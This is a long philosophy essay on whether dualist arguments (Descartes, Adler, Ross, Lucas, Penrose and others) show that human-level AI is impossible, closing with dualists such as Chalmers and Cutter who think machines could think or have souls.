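Descartes's doubts about complexity and about the soul begin as a single argument. He says that machines will fail both tests because they would need too many parts, which is an objection about feasible resources, like Kassan's objection about synapses. Unlike Kassan, he then concludes that since people do pass both tests, something other than the body must be at work in them if no arrangement of bodily parts could be enough.

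The premise sounds plausible for a machine that needs a separate part for each response. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>30</sup> strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, the machine would need a trillion separate responses just for the first sentence of a conversation.

But a machine does not always need a separate part for each case. There are 10<sup>20</sup> ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits, so nobody could build an adding machine with a separate part for every sum. A child can do any of these sums after learning the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Mechanical calculators use the same method. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, is a universal instrument in a sense Descartes did not foresee.

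This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that machines must fail, but it does not show that a program for good conversation exists. Carabantes López (2016) judged that Descartes's forecast still held after nearly four centuries, though AI systems have since become far better at both tests.

Descartes had other arguments for the soul, which do not depend on how many parts a machine would need. The philosopher John Cottingham suggested that complexity forced Descartes back on scholastic ideas that he derided in his scientific work. A reviewer of *Cartesian Reflections* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that this makes it sound as if Descartes had no earlier philosophical commitments. The objection is reasonable, and rejecting the premise about complexity answers only his argument from behaviour.

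Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, questions whether Descartes meant to set a limit on imitation. On Newman's reading, failing the tests shows that a thing lacks reason, but passing them does not show that it has reason. The last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a person's deliberate push knocked over the first, so the effect does not always reveal the cause. If Newman is right, a machine that passed both tests would not have proved Descartes wrong. But anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why Descartes wrote that machines could "never" use words as people do.

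### The argument from abstract thought

Another argument for a non-physical mind, much older than Descartes's, is about what people can think rather than how they behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle reasoned that a bodily organ responds only to certain things, as the eye responds to light but not to sound. He thought the intellect can grasp every kind of thing, and concluded that it has no bodily organ. This doesn't seem to follow, because a physical thing can represent many subjects without having a sense organ for each. A printed book, made only of paper and ink, can describe colours, sounds and numbers.

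Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, developed Aristotle's view and did not think of a person as a soul that happens to use a body. Edward Feser (2017), a philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, explains that on this view the intellect is not bodily but normally needs sensation and imagination, which are bodily. Followers of Aquinas therefore expect brain injuries to disrupt thought. They also believe that the intellect survives death but can do little by itself, and Feser compares dying to a "full body amputation".

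The American philosopher Mortimer Adler gave a simple version of the argument in *Is Intellect Immaterial?* (published online in 2014). The word "dog" applies to any dog, whatever its breed, size or colour, and so does the concept that gives the word its meaning. But everything physical is an individual thing, such as one particular poodle. Nobody has ever seen a triangle in general, only triangles of some particular shape and size. Adler concluded that concepts cannot exist in matter, and that the brain is therefore necessary for conceptual thought but not sufficient.

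The weak step in the argument is the inference from the fact that a concept applies to many things to a conclusion about what the concept is made of. A particular patch of ink can spell "dog" and apply to every dog, and a particular pattern of brain activity might also apply to every dog. Adler would answer that the ink has its meaning only because somebody has the concept. That may be true, but it does not show that a brain state needs something non-physical to give it meaning. In a 1993 talk to AI researchers, published as *Presentation on Intelligence*, Adler admitted to one unproved assumption, that anything material is a particular individual. A physicalist can accept this assumption and still hold that a particular thing can represent a general one.

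### Ross's adding machine

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, gave a more rigorous argument. Its premises are that some human thinking follows one definite rule and no other, and that no physical process does so. Ross concluded that such thinking cannot be wholly physical, though he allowed that it may need a physical medium, such as speech.

For the premise about physical processes, Ross adapted an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which resembles addition for small numbers:

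x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The two rules give these results:

| Numbers | Addition | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose a calculator has only ever worked with numbers below 57. Everything it has done fits both addition and quus. Someone could distinguish the two by entering 68 and 57, but other versions of quus have a cut-off so high that the calculator will wear out before anyone enters a number that large. No answer the calculator ever gives will show whether it is following addition or one of those versions.

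Ross says that opening the machine to see how it works will not help, however minutely anyone describes the mechanism. For example, an old adding machine with eight number wheels cannot handle a sum with nine digits, though addition covers numbers of every length. To say that the machine nevertheless follows the rule for addition, one has to imagine a larger machine with more wheels, and nothing about the eight existing wheels determines how the imaginary ones would turn.

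Ross writes, "The machine adds the way puppets walk." He means that the machine follows none of the candidate rules, not just that observers cannot tell which one it follows, because really adding would exclude every rival rule.

He thinks people are different. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, barring mistakes, would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the right sum for any other pair. Logical reasoning is similar. From "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", a person infers that the street is wet. The inference is valid because no argument of that form, including those nobody will ever think of, has true premises and a false conclusion. Ross holds that reasoning that only approximated the form would not be valid.

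Ross argues that machines don't understand what they are doing, but he doesn't deny that they can perform as well as people. He accepts that they get the same results, "perhaps even more reliably". On his account, a physical process can agree with addition in every case that ever comes up, so a machine could always give the right answer without really adding.

### Whether people follow definite rules either

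The obvious reply is that people are in the same position as the calculator. A person does only a finite number of sums in a lifetime, makes mistakes, and cannot keep very long numbers in mind. Kripke raised the puzzle about people as well as machines. He asked what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition rather than quus, and drew the sceptical conclusion that no fact settles it.

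People feel sure that they mean addition, but this feeling does not prove that they do. Someone's brain might produce the answer 5 for any sum with numbers above some enormous cut-off. Until that person met such a sum, they would feel as sure as everyone else that they were adding.

Ross had two answers to the claim that people only simulate addition. First, he argued that if nobody really adds or reasons validly, there is no place left for logic or mathematics, and chess players cannot castle but only simulate castling. Second, he thought the claim defeats itself. Anyone who says that people merely approximate addition must have addition itself in mind, and thinking of it definitely enough to deny that anyone does it is already definite thought.

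The second answer works against someone who says that no thought is about anything definite, but a physicalist does not have to say that. A physicalist can hold that people really do add, and that what makes it adding is a large pattern of physical facts about how they learned, check their answers, correct one another and use the results. Ross would answer that any such pattern also fits some bizarre rival rule. But then he is asking for a kind of definiteness that no evidence could reveal, and his confidence that people have it rests mainly on how things seem to them.

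Ross's argument that we would lose too much by denying definite thought also contains a tension. He says that real adding is essential to the reliability of human reasoning, but also that machines never really add and may still be more reliable at arithmetic than people are. If so, reliable arithmetic does not require the definite thought he describes, and the success of mathematics is weaker evidence for such thought than he supposes.

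Supposing that the mind is non-physical does not obviously solve the puzzle either, because someone would still have to explain what makes a non-physical process follow addition rather than quus. Ross offers no mechanism for this, and he remarks that the way human understanding separates a shape from its matter is beyond any known science. The argument still has defenders. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers objections from several philosophers, including Peter Dillard and Paul Churchland. The argument seems unresolved, but even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a machine to do worse than a person at any task.

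### Modern writers who expect machines to fail

In the chapter on artificial intelligence in his book *Intellect* (1990), Adler accepted that engineers would probably build computers with more components and connections than the human brain. But he predicted that no machine would ever perform indistinguishably from a human, because it would lack an immaterial intellect.

Like Descartes, Adler chose conversation as the test. He thought it was too unpredictable for anyone to program in advance. A successful machine would have to learn a natural language, including common nouns such as "dog", and he believed that only an immaterial intellect could give such nouns their general meaning. Emotions and moods did not matter to the test. He called success "highly improbable" but not impossible, and he wanted engineers to keep trying. He wrote that he would admit his arguments were wrong if they built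 a machine that could converse with a human being.

That makes Adler's view unusually easy to test. It also adds a good deal to the argument from abstract thought. Ross believed that a machine could give all the right answers without really thinking. Adler believed that the lack of real thought would show in the answers, but his argument about concepts does not explain why a machine would need the concept of a dog to use the word "dog" correctly. He said that rats and machines can learn to respond to triangles as a group without understanding what a triangle is. A machine might likewise converse well without understanding what it says.

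The engineer Robert Marks argues in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that computers can only follow algorithms, and that human creativity, understanding and conscious experience are not algorithmic. His claims about understanding and experience concern what a machine has inside rather than what it can do. But he also expects a limit on performance, that programs will not produce anything genuinely creative, meaning something that goes beyond what their programmers can explain. Even if human thought is not computable, it does not follow that it depends on a soul. Penrose, for example, thinks that human thought is not computable but that a physical process produces it.

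Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon, argues partly from his experience of operating on the brain that the human powers of reasoning and free choice are immaterial. His main objection to thinking machines is that thoughts are about things, whereas a computer handles symbols without regard to their meaning. Searle made a similar objection, though he thought the brain produces meaning through physical processes. Egnor's objection is to the claim that machines can understand, so it would apply even to a computer that answered every question correctly.

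### The Vatican's position

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, sets out the Catholic Church's view. It follows Aquinas in describing a human being as a unity of body and soul. On this view, spirit and matter together form a single nature, and the soul is not a part stored inside the body. Intellect and free will belong to the soul, but the human spirit does not normally gain knowledge without the body.

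The departments accept that AI can produce text and images that people cannot tell from human work, and that it can surpass people in many specialised fields. But in their view it has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". They object to defining intelligence by what a system does, because they regard human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which includes loving, choosing and seeking the truth. They say that a machine can simulate an empathetic response but cannot feel empathy.

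In some passages the departments go further, writing that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework" with inherent limitations and that it cannot currently replicate moral discernment. If moral discernment includes giving good advice about hard choices, the second claim is partly about performance, though the word "currently" leaves room for change. Several of the limits they mention come from the machine's lack of a body and a personal history, not directly from its lack of a soul, so a robot that grew up among people might overcome some of them.

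The Church's account of human worth does not depend on machines being less capable than people. The Vatican bases human dignity on people's creation in the image of God, and says that unborn children and unconscious people have it regardless of their abilities. In May 2026 the Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) whose stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". That aim concerns how to treat people, so someone could share it while expecting machines to match human performance at every task.

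### The four claims that the doubt needs

To get from a non-physical mind to the conclusion that nobody can build human-level AI, one has to establish all of the following:

1. The human mind has a non-physical part.
2. That part changes what people do.
3. Nothing could behave as intelligently as a person without it.
4. Engineers can neither make such a part nor join one to a machine.

Aquinas's, Adler's and Ross's versions of the argument from abstract thought support the claim that the mind has a non-physical part. Egnor's point about meaning also supports it, if no physical thing can have meaning by itself. Most physicalists reject these arguments, and some also appeal to findings from brain research.

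Descartes assumed that reason changes behaviour, since he used it to explain how people converse. Ross's argument does not support this assumption. Even if a non-physical act of adding makes a person say "125", a brain that only simulated adding could have produced the same word. Causal closure is also an objection to the idea that a non-physical mind moves the body, and epiphenomenalists reject that idea.

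The main support for the claim that intelligent behaviour requires the non-physical part comes from Descartes's two tests, Adler's prediction about conversation and Marks's claim about creativity. All three depend on machines continuing to fail. Adler thought that each failure would make it more likely that the intellect is immaterial, but Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, also predict that machines will fail at conversation. A failure could mean that the machine lacks the non-physical part, that the brain is too complex to model, or that engineers have not yet found the right method.

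Success in building human-level AI would be stronger evidence than failure, though weaker than Adler believed. He wrote that a machine that could do everything the human mind does would prove that the brain is enough to produce human thought. But he also observed that aeroplanes do not fly the way birds do. A machine might likewise converse by a different method from the one people use. Its success would then show that intelligent behaviour does not require a non-physical part, but not that people lack one.

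Proponents have offered the least argument for the claim that engineers could not supply the missing part. Adler simply described an AI machine as "a purely material contraption". Descartes wrote that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it specially. But he also regarded the human body as a machine that God had made and closely joined to a soul. His view therefore leaves open whether a machine could have a soul, even though engineers could not make one from matter. Some later dualists have argued that an artificial machine could have a soul.

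## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

Descartes and Adler predicted that machines would fail to match people, but neither could prove it. Some later writers believe they can prove it using a theorem about the limits of formal reasoning that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check every step of a proof without any grasp of what the symbols mean. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, writes S(x) for the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of its axioms are

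x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

From these it follows that S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), or in ordinary notation 1 + 1 = 2.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false.

Gödel found a way to number the statements and proofs of a system, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what the system can prove. For any system F that includes enough arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G(F) that in effect states, "F cannot prove this sentence."

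Suppose F could prove G(F). F is strong enough to check that proof, so it could also prove that F can prove G(F). But that is the negation of G(F), so F would have proved a contradiction. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F). Since G(F) states that F cannot prove G(F), it is then true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the general result that every consistent system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's second theorem adds that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. F can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If it could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G(F), which is impossible.

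### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind:

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation.
2. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. The statements that the machine can produce as true are the ones that the system can prove.
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
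4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine programmed to keep adding Gödel sentences forever would have to follow some rule, and the system that includes that rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must put forward one definite machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do.

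Turing had considered this argument in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question one machine fails on has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was not claiming people are superior. He accepted that machines outdo people in some respects and that the question they fail on is minor, even trivial, but he argued that a single difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not the same.

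This reply makes the argument much less relevant to human-level AI. A machine that failed only on an obscure sentence about itself could still have human-level intelligence. Most people never think about a Gödel sentence, and the one for a system as complicated as a brain would probably be far too long for anyone to read.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. This conclusion holds only in Lucas's own sense of "machine". He allowed that a very complicated arrangement of "valves and relays" might stop being predictable, begin to have a mind of its own, and even answer Gödel questions correctly. He would then say that its makers had created a mind and not a machine, because nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts, though most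 other people would call it artificial intelligence.

### Whether people can see that the sentence is true

The fourth step of Lucas's argument depends on an unstated condition. Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and a machine that works by the rules of F can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent.

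Lucas was aware of the problem. He thought that people must assume their own consistency for thought to be possible, and that they can support the assumption with informal arguments. But trusting one's own reasoning in general is different from checking that a particular system is consistent. People have good grounds for believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they would have far weaker grounds for believing the same of a system that captured everything a human mind can do.

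Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that such a system might be as complex as the brain itself, and that there is no reason to think people could tell whether it was consistent. The system could be a program that simulates a brain, takes in a statement, runs for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a tidy list of axioms. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program.

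Neuroscientists might be able to discover which formal system, F, a person is by examining the brain. Chalmers answers that this would not produce a contradiction, because the person would be using information from outside F. Gödel's theorem prevents F from proving G(F) with its own resources, but not from accepting G(F) after learning something new.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, tests the argument under assumptions generous to Lucas. He imagines a mind that knows every truth of basic logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Even so, results by the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson show that the principles Lucas seems to rely on cannot prove that such a mind surpasses every machine.

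### People make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system would assert anything, whereas people withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict. He regarded human inconsistencies as malfunctions, and thought that a machine that corrected its mistakes would still have a Gödel sentence.

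The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who revived the argument in two books, gives a similar answer. Penrose (1996) says he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, because mathematical errors can be corrected. He grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how computational beings could have any access to such an ideal.

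A program could use reliable methods most of the time and catch many of its own errors, but still never reach some mathematical truths. Real mathematicians may have the same limits, and human-level AI only has to match them, not an ideal mathematician.

### Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951. He wrote that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems that no humanly conceivable proof could settle, or both.

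Suppose an ideal mathematician has unlimited time and proves only truths, and some machine, working by the rules of a system F, can prove exactly what this mathematician can. Then F proves only truths, so it is consistent, and G(F) is true but F cannot prove it. The mathematician therefore cannot prove G(F) either, so no human ever could.

Gödel called his either-or conclusion a "mathematically established fact". Koellner derives it rigorously from explicit principles about truth and proof, but Avron (2020) lists several logicians and philosophers who have criticised it. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he had proved either. His argument left open the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings.

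He thought both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematical objects seem to exist independently of human thought. Unsolvable problems would not prevent human-level AI, however, since a machine does not have to solve problems that no person could.

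### Penrose's argument of 1994

Lucas's critics say that people could not recognise the system that describes them. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered an argument that does not require them to. A mathematician only has to suppose, "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of mathematical proof that humans can in principle use. The mathematician then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
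2. My methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, the larger system, F′, is sound as well.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true from the supposition that I am F. F′ contains all my methods and that supposition, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′) too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

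The same reasoning applies to any other system. Chalmers considers it much more challenging than Lucas's argument, because nobody has to inspect F and find that it is sound. He thinks the mistake lies in the mathematician's certainty that "my methods of proof are sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this kind of certainty leads to a contradiction by itself. The proof uses a sentence that refers to the thinker's own beliefs:

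G: I do not believe G.

Suppose someone believes G. On reflection, they will also believe that they believe it. But G is the claim that they do not believe G, so their beliefs are inconsistent. Someone who is certain that their beliefs are consistent can follow this reasoning and conclude that they do not believe G. But that conclusion is G, so they now believe G, and their beliefs are inconsistent.

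The proof does not assume that the thinker is a computer, so a being with a non-physical mind and the same powers of reasoning would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers therefore concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. People may be sound, but they cannot know it with complete certainty. In a review quoted in Sarma's *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), McCullough describes this as a limit on people's ability to reason about their own reasoning, not a way in which computers fall short of people.

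Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument covers only statements that a particular computation will never stop. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is of this kind, since it implies that a program searching for an exception will never stop. Gödel's sentences are also of this kind, but the sentence about belief is not. Penrose imagines a being that gives verdicts only on such statements and is always right. He sees nothing wrong with it privately believing that it is sound.

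This restriction may not save the argument, which still has to use the idea that everything F proves is true. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, one that can apply even to statements about truth itself, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on that notion either make the reasoning invalid or bring in further assumptions. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* also concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument, though it describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy gives a sound argument. Someone might therefore still repair the argument, but the version Penrose gave does not establish his conclusion.

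Penrose accepts that people might be using a sound algorithm that they could never recognise as sound, but he finds it hard to believe. Advanced mathematics did not help our distant ancestors survive, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for it. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand that also works for mathematics. This is plausible, but he needs a further reason to think that this ability is not computational. In 2026, AI systems running on ordinary computers found proofs of famous conjectures, which makes his doubt about algorithms less persuasive.

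### Microtubules

Penrose holds that thought is physical but not computable, so he concludes that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in an unsolved problem in quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but only one state appears when someone measures it. The theory uses one procedure for how superpositions develop over time and a different one for measurement.

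Penrose proposes that superpositions end by themselves through a physical event he calls "objective reduction". On his account, a superposition of different arrangements of matter is also a superposition of different shapes of space-time. This combination of shapes is unstable and eventually collapses to one of them, and Penrose suggests that the outcome is not computable.

Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that act as tracks for moving material around a cell. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* explains that their shape might protect them from the noise of the rest of the neuron. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR), proteins in the microtubules of thousands of neurons enter a superposition together. When the superposition ends, the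 outcome changes the strength of many synapses at once. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation and Physical Law*, a 2019 talk, Penrose adds that each such event brings a moment of "proto-consciousness", and that vast numbers of these moments together make up conscious experience.

Much of this was speculative when Penrose defended it in 1996. He acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that microtubules process information as Hameroff proposed, and that it would be an "extraordinary challenge" to see how a superposition could extend across many neurons. Critics pointed to colchicine, a gout drug that breaks down microtubules but does not affect patients' minds. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules there resist it.

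Hameroff has argued that the way anaesthetics act on microtubules supports the theory. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. They injected rats with either a drug that stabilises microtubules or an inactive fluid, then gave them the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns a rat over when it is on its back.

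This is some evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but the experiment did not look for superpositions. Microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, so the drug might have delayed unconsciousness by ordinary chemical means. Even proof of a quantum process would not be enough for Penrose, because computers can simulate ordinary quantum processes, though slowly, and he needs one that is not computable. In the most similar proposals by other physicists, the outcome is random, and Penrose calls his own reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "far from conclusive".

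### Building a device that uses the same process

Even if human thought were not computable, this would show that the mind has a non-physical part only if every physical process is computable, as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies. Penrose rejects that principle and maintains that thought is physical. The logician Solomon Feferman complained that Penrose had merely replaced "the conscious mind is nothing but a computer" with "nothing but sub-atomic physics". Penrose replied that he wanted a radical change in the basis of physics.

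Penrose agrees with Chalmers that if the brain uses a non-computable process, engineers might be able to use it too. In an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, he said that people who knew how to harness it could in principle build "a non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent", but he insisted that they would not do it by computing. His theory therefore does not support the idea that the mind has an ingredient engineers could never duplicate.

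## Dualists who think human-level AI is possible

Some dualists accept that machines could think, much as Penrose does. They hold that a machine with the right structure would have experiences, or even a soul, because God or the laws of nature would supply them. Other philosophers treat a machine's performance as a separate question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Alexander Pruss thinks it "not unlikely" that robots will one day appear to function just as a person does, and asks only whether such robots would be persons.

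### Turing's reply to the theological objection

In 1950 Turing considered what he called the theological objection, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul. God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, the objection goes, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted no part of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He argued that it seriously restricts God's power. He granted that God cannot make one equal to two, but he thought God could surely give a soul to an elephant. One might expect God to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought the same argument applied to machines. People find it harder to accept for machines, but he took this to mean only that they think God less likely to consider a machine suitable for a soul.

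He added that building such a machine would not usurp God's power to create souls, any more than having children does. Like parents, who produce a body to which God gives a soul, the machine's builders would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing called his reply "mere speculation", and Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the theological objection and concludes that the reply fails. The reply does not show that God *would* give a machine a soul. But someone who calls human-level AI impossible because machines have no souls must hold that machines could never have them, which is hard to reconcile with belief in an all-powerful God.

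### Experience tied to organisation

Chalmers gives a non-theological reason for thinking that machines could be conscious. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room, to explain why experience seems to be something more than the physical facts. Mary knows everything about the physical processes involved in colour vision, but she does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks this gap is limited to experience. Complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might still be enough to tell whether it is alive and whether it is intelligent.

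Even if experience is non-physical, laws of nature might connect it to physical things. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) proposes a principle about this connection, organisational invariance: any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in fine enough detail, have exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the possible states of each part, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the system's inputs. The description is detailed enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. For a brain, describing the neurons is probably enough.

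Not every property depends on organisation alone. A simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like being a computer in this respect, while biological naturalists such as Seth suspect it is more like wetness. Block observed that the people of China could in principle reproduce a brain's organisation, and he found it bizarre to suppose that the group would have a mind. Chalmers answers that a mass of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons does have a mind, even though that seems just as strange.

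### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

To get beyond conflicting intuitions, Chalmers imagines a man, here called Dave, at a basketball game. Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a noisy crowd and has a throbbing headache. The "fading qualia" argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot made of silicon chips has exactly Dave's functional organisation but experiences nothing.
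2. Surgeons could turn Dave into a copy of this robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. His behaviour would stay the same throughout.
3. Dave begins with vivid experiences and ends with none, so they must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If they vanish suddenly, the replacement of one neuron wipes out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and the point at which it happened would be arbitrary.
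5. If they fade, there is a stage at which Dave sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He still says and believes that the red is bright, the crowd is loud and his head is throbbing. He is conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot is probably conscious after all.

The robot might still have different experiences from Dave's, such as seeing blue where he sees red. Chalmers argues against this with "dancing qualia". If gradual replacement turned red into blue, at least one replacement of a tenth of the brain would make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in Dave's head beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time someone flipped the switch, Dave's experience of the apple on his desk would change from red to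 blue or back. But the switch would not affect his brain's organisation, so he would notice nothing, even if he were paying full attention.

Chalmers presents these as arguments about what is plausible, not as proofs. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima accuse him of using a term in two senses in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*. Chalmers once considered the dancing qualia argument stronger but now prefers the fading qualia argument.

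### Whether consciousness can have a blurred edge

The main recent objection to the fading argument is that it overlooks a third possibility, in which Dave's experience neither fades to pink nor stops at a definite point. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, supposes that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. It is vague how much of a system must be living tissue before it counts as a brain. Halfway through the operation, then, there may be no fact about whether Dave still has his original vivid experience, although he definitely has no other.

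Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

This reply needs a further assumption. If the surgeons began with all the neurons that handle vision, one might expect Dave to lose his sight but keep his other experiences, while insisting that he could see. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that a part of the brain's activity produces experience only as part of the whole pattern. He calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that a being could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

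Mogensen also defends the possibility that experience disappears suddenly. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Dave's experience might deteriorate in the same way, with the world looking as vivid as ever until the experience stops.

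The objection shows that Chalmers's argument is not conclusive, but it fits better with the view that experience is brain activity than with property dualism. If experience is a separate property with its own laws, it would be odd for those laws to depend on whether something counts as a brain.

Substance dualists can answer Chalmers differently. Searle suggested that a patient might notice in horror that he was going blind while his voice, out of his control, went on reporting a red object. Chalmers replied that there is no room for this new belief in a system whose organisation has not changed, unless one is "a dualist of a very strong variety". Someone who thinks that beliefs belong to a soul can accept that the patient gains a new belief while his brain's organisation stays the same. An interactionist might also deny that a chip could do a neuron's job, if part of the job is to respond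 to the soul. Chalmers assumes that a chip could, and on that assumption the silicon brain performs as well as Dave whether or not it is conscious.

### Cutter's hypothesis about machines with souls

The philosopher Brian Cutter (2025) offers people who believe in souls a view closer to Turing's. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, he defends the hypothesis that some future AI systems will have immaterial souls. He assumes that substance dualism is true of human beings and that engineers will eventually build human-level AI whose internal organisation resembles the brain's in some abstract way. He leaves it to others to forecast whether and when this will happen.

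Cutter uses "soul" to mean an immaterial thing that is the basis of capacities such as consciousness, thought and rational choice. A body has a soul only if one directly affects the other. He assumes that bodies do not receive souls at random, since dualists confidently expect the next human baby to have one. So there must be physical conditions under which a soul reliably arrives, whether matter produces it or God creates it. Cutter asks whether a machine could meet such conditions.

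Cutter's first argument compares machines with aliens. He describes aliens who use language, make art and have governments. Their nervous systems process information roughly as ours do, but they are made of green goo with no carbon in it. Cutter says that if humans have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that these aliens do too. A human-level machine would also resemble us in behaviour and organisation but differ in material. A critic who treats the two cases differently has to find something a soul requires that humans and the aliens have but machines lack.

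The other argument is that a soul joins any body fit to receive one. Human bodies suit souls in several ways. The senses produce detailed internal states that track the surroundings, which give a soul something to perceive with. The body can do enough different things to express a complicated inner life, and the brain stores memories and works as a scratch pad for reasoning. A soul joined to a rock would have almost nothing to perceive and no way to act. The human body's advantages depend on how it is organised and what it can do, so a machine organised in a similar way would be equally fit.

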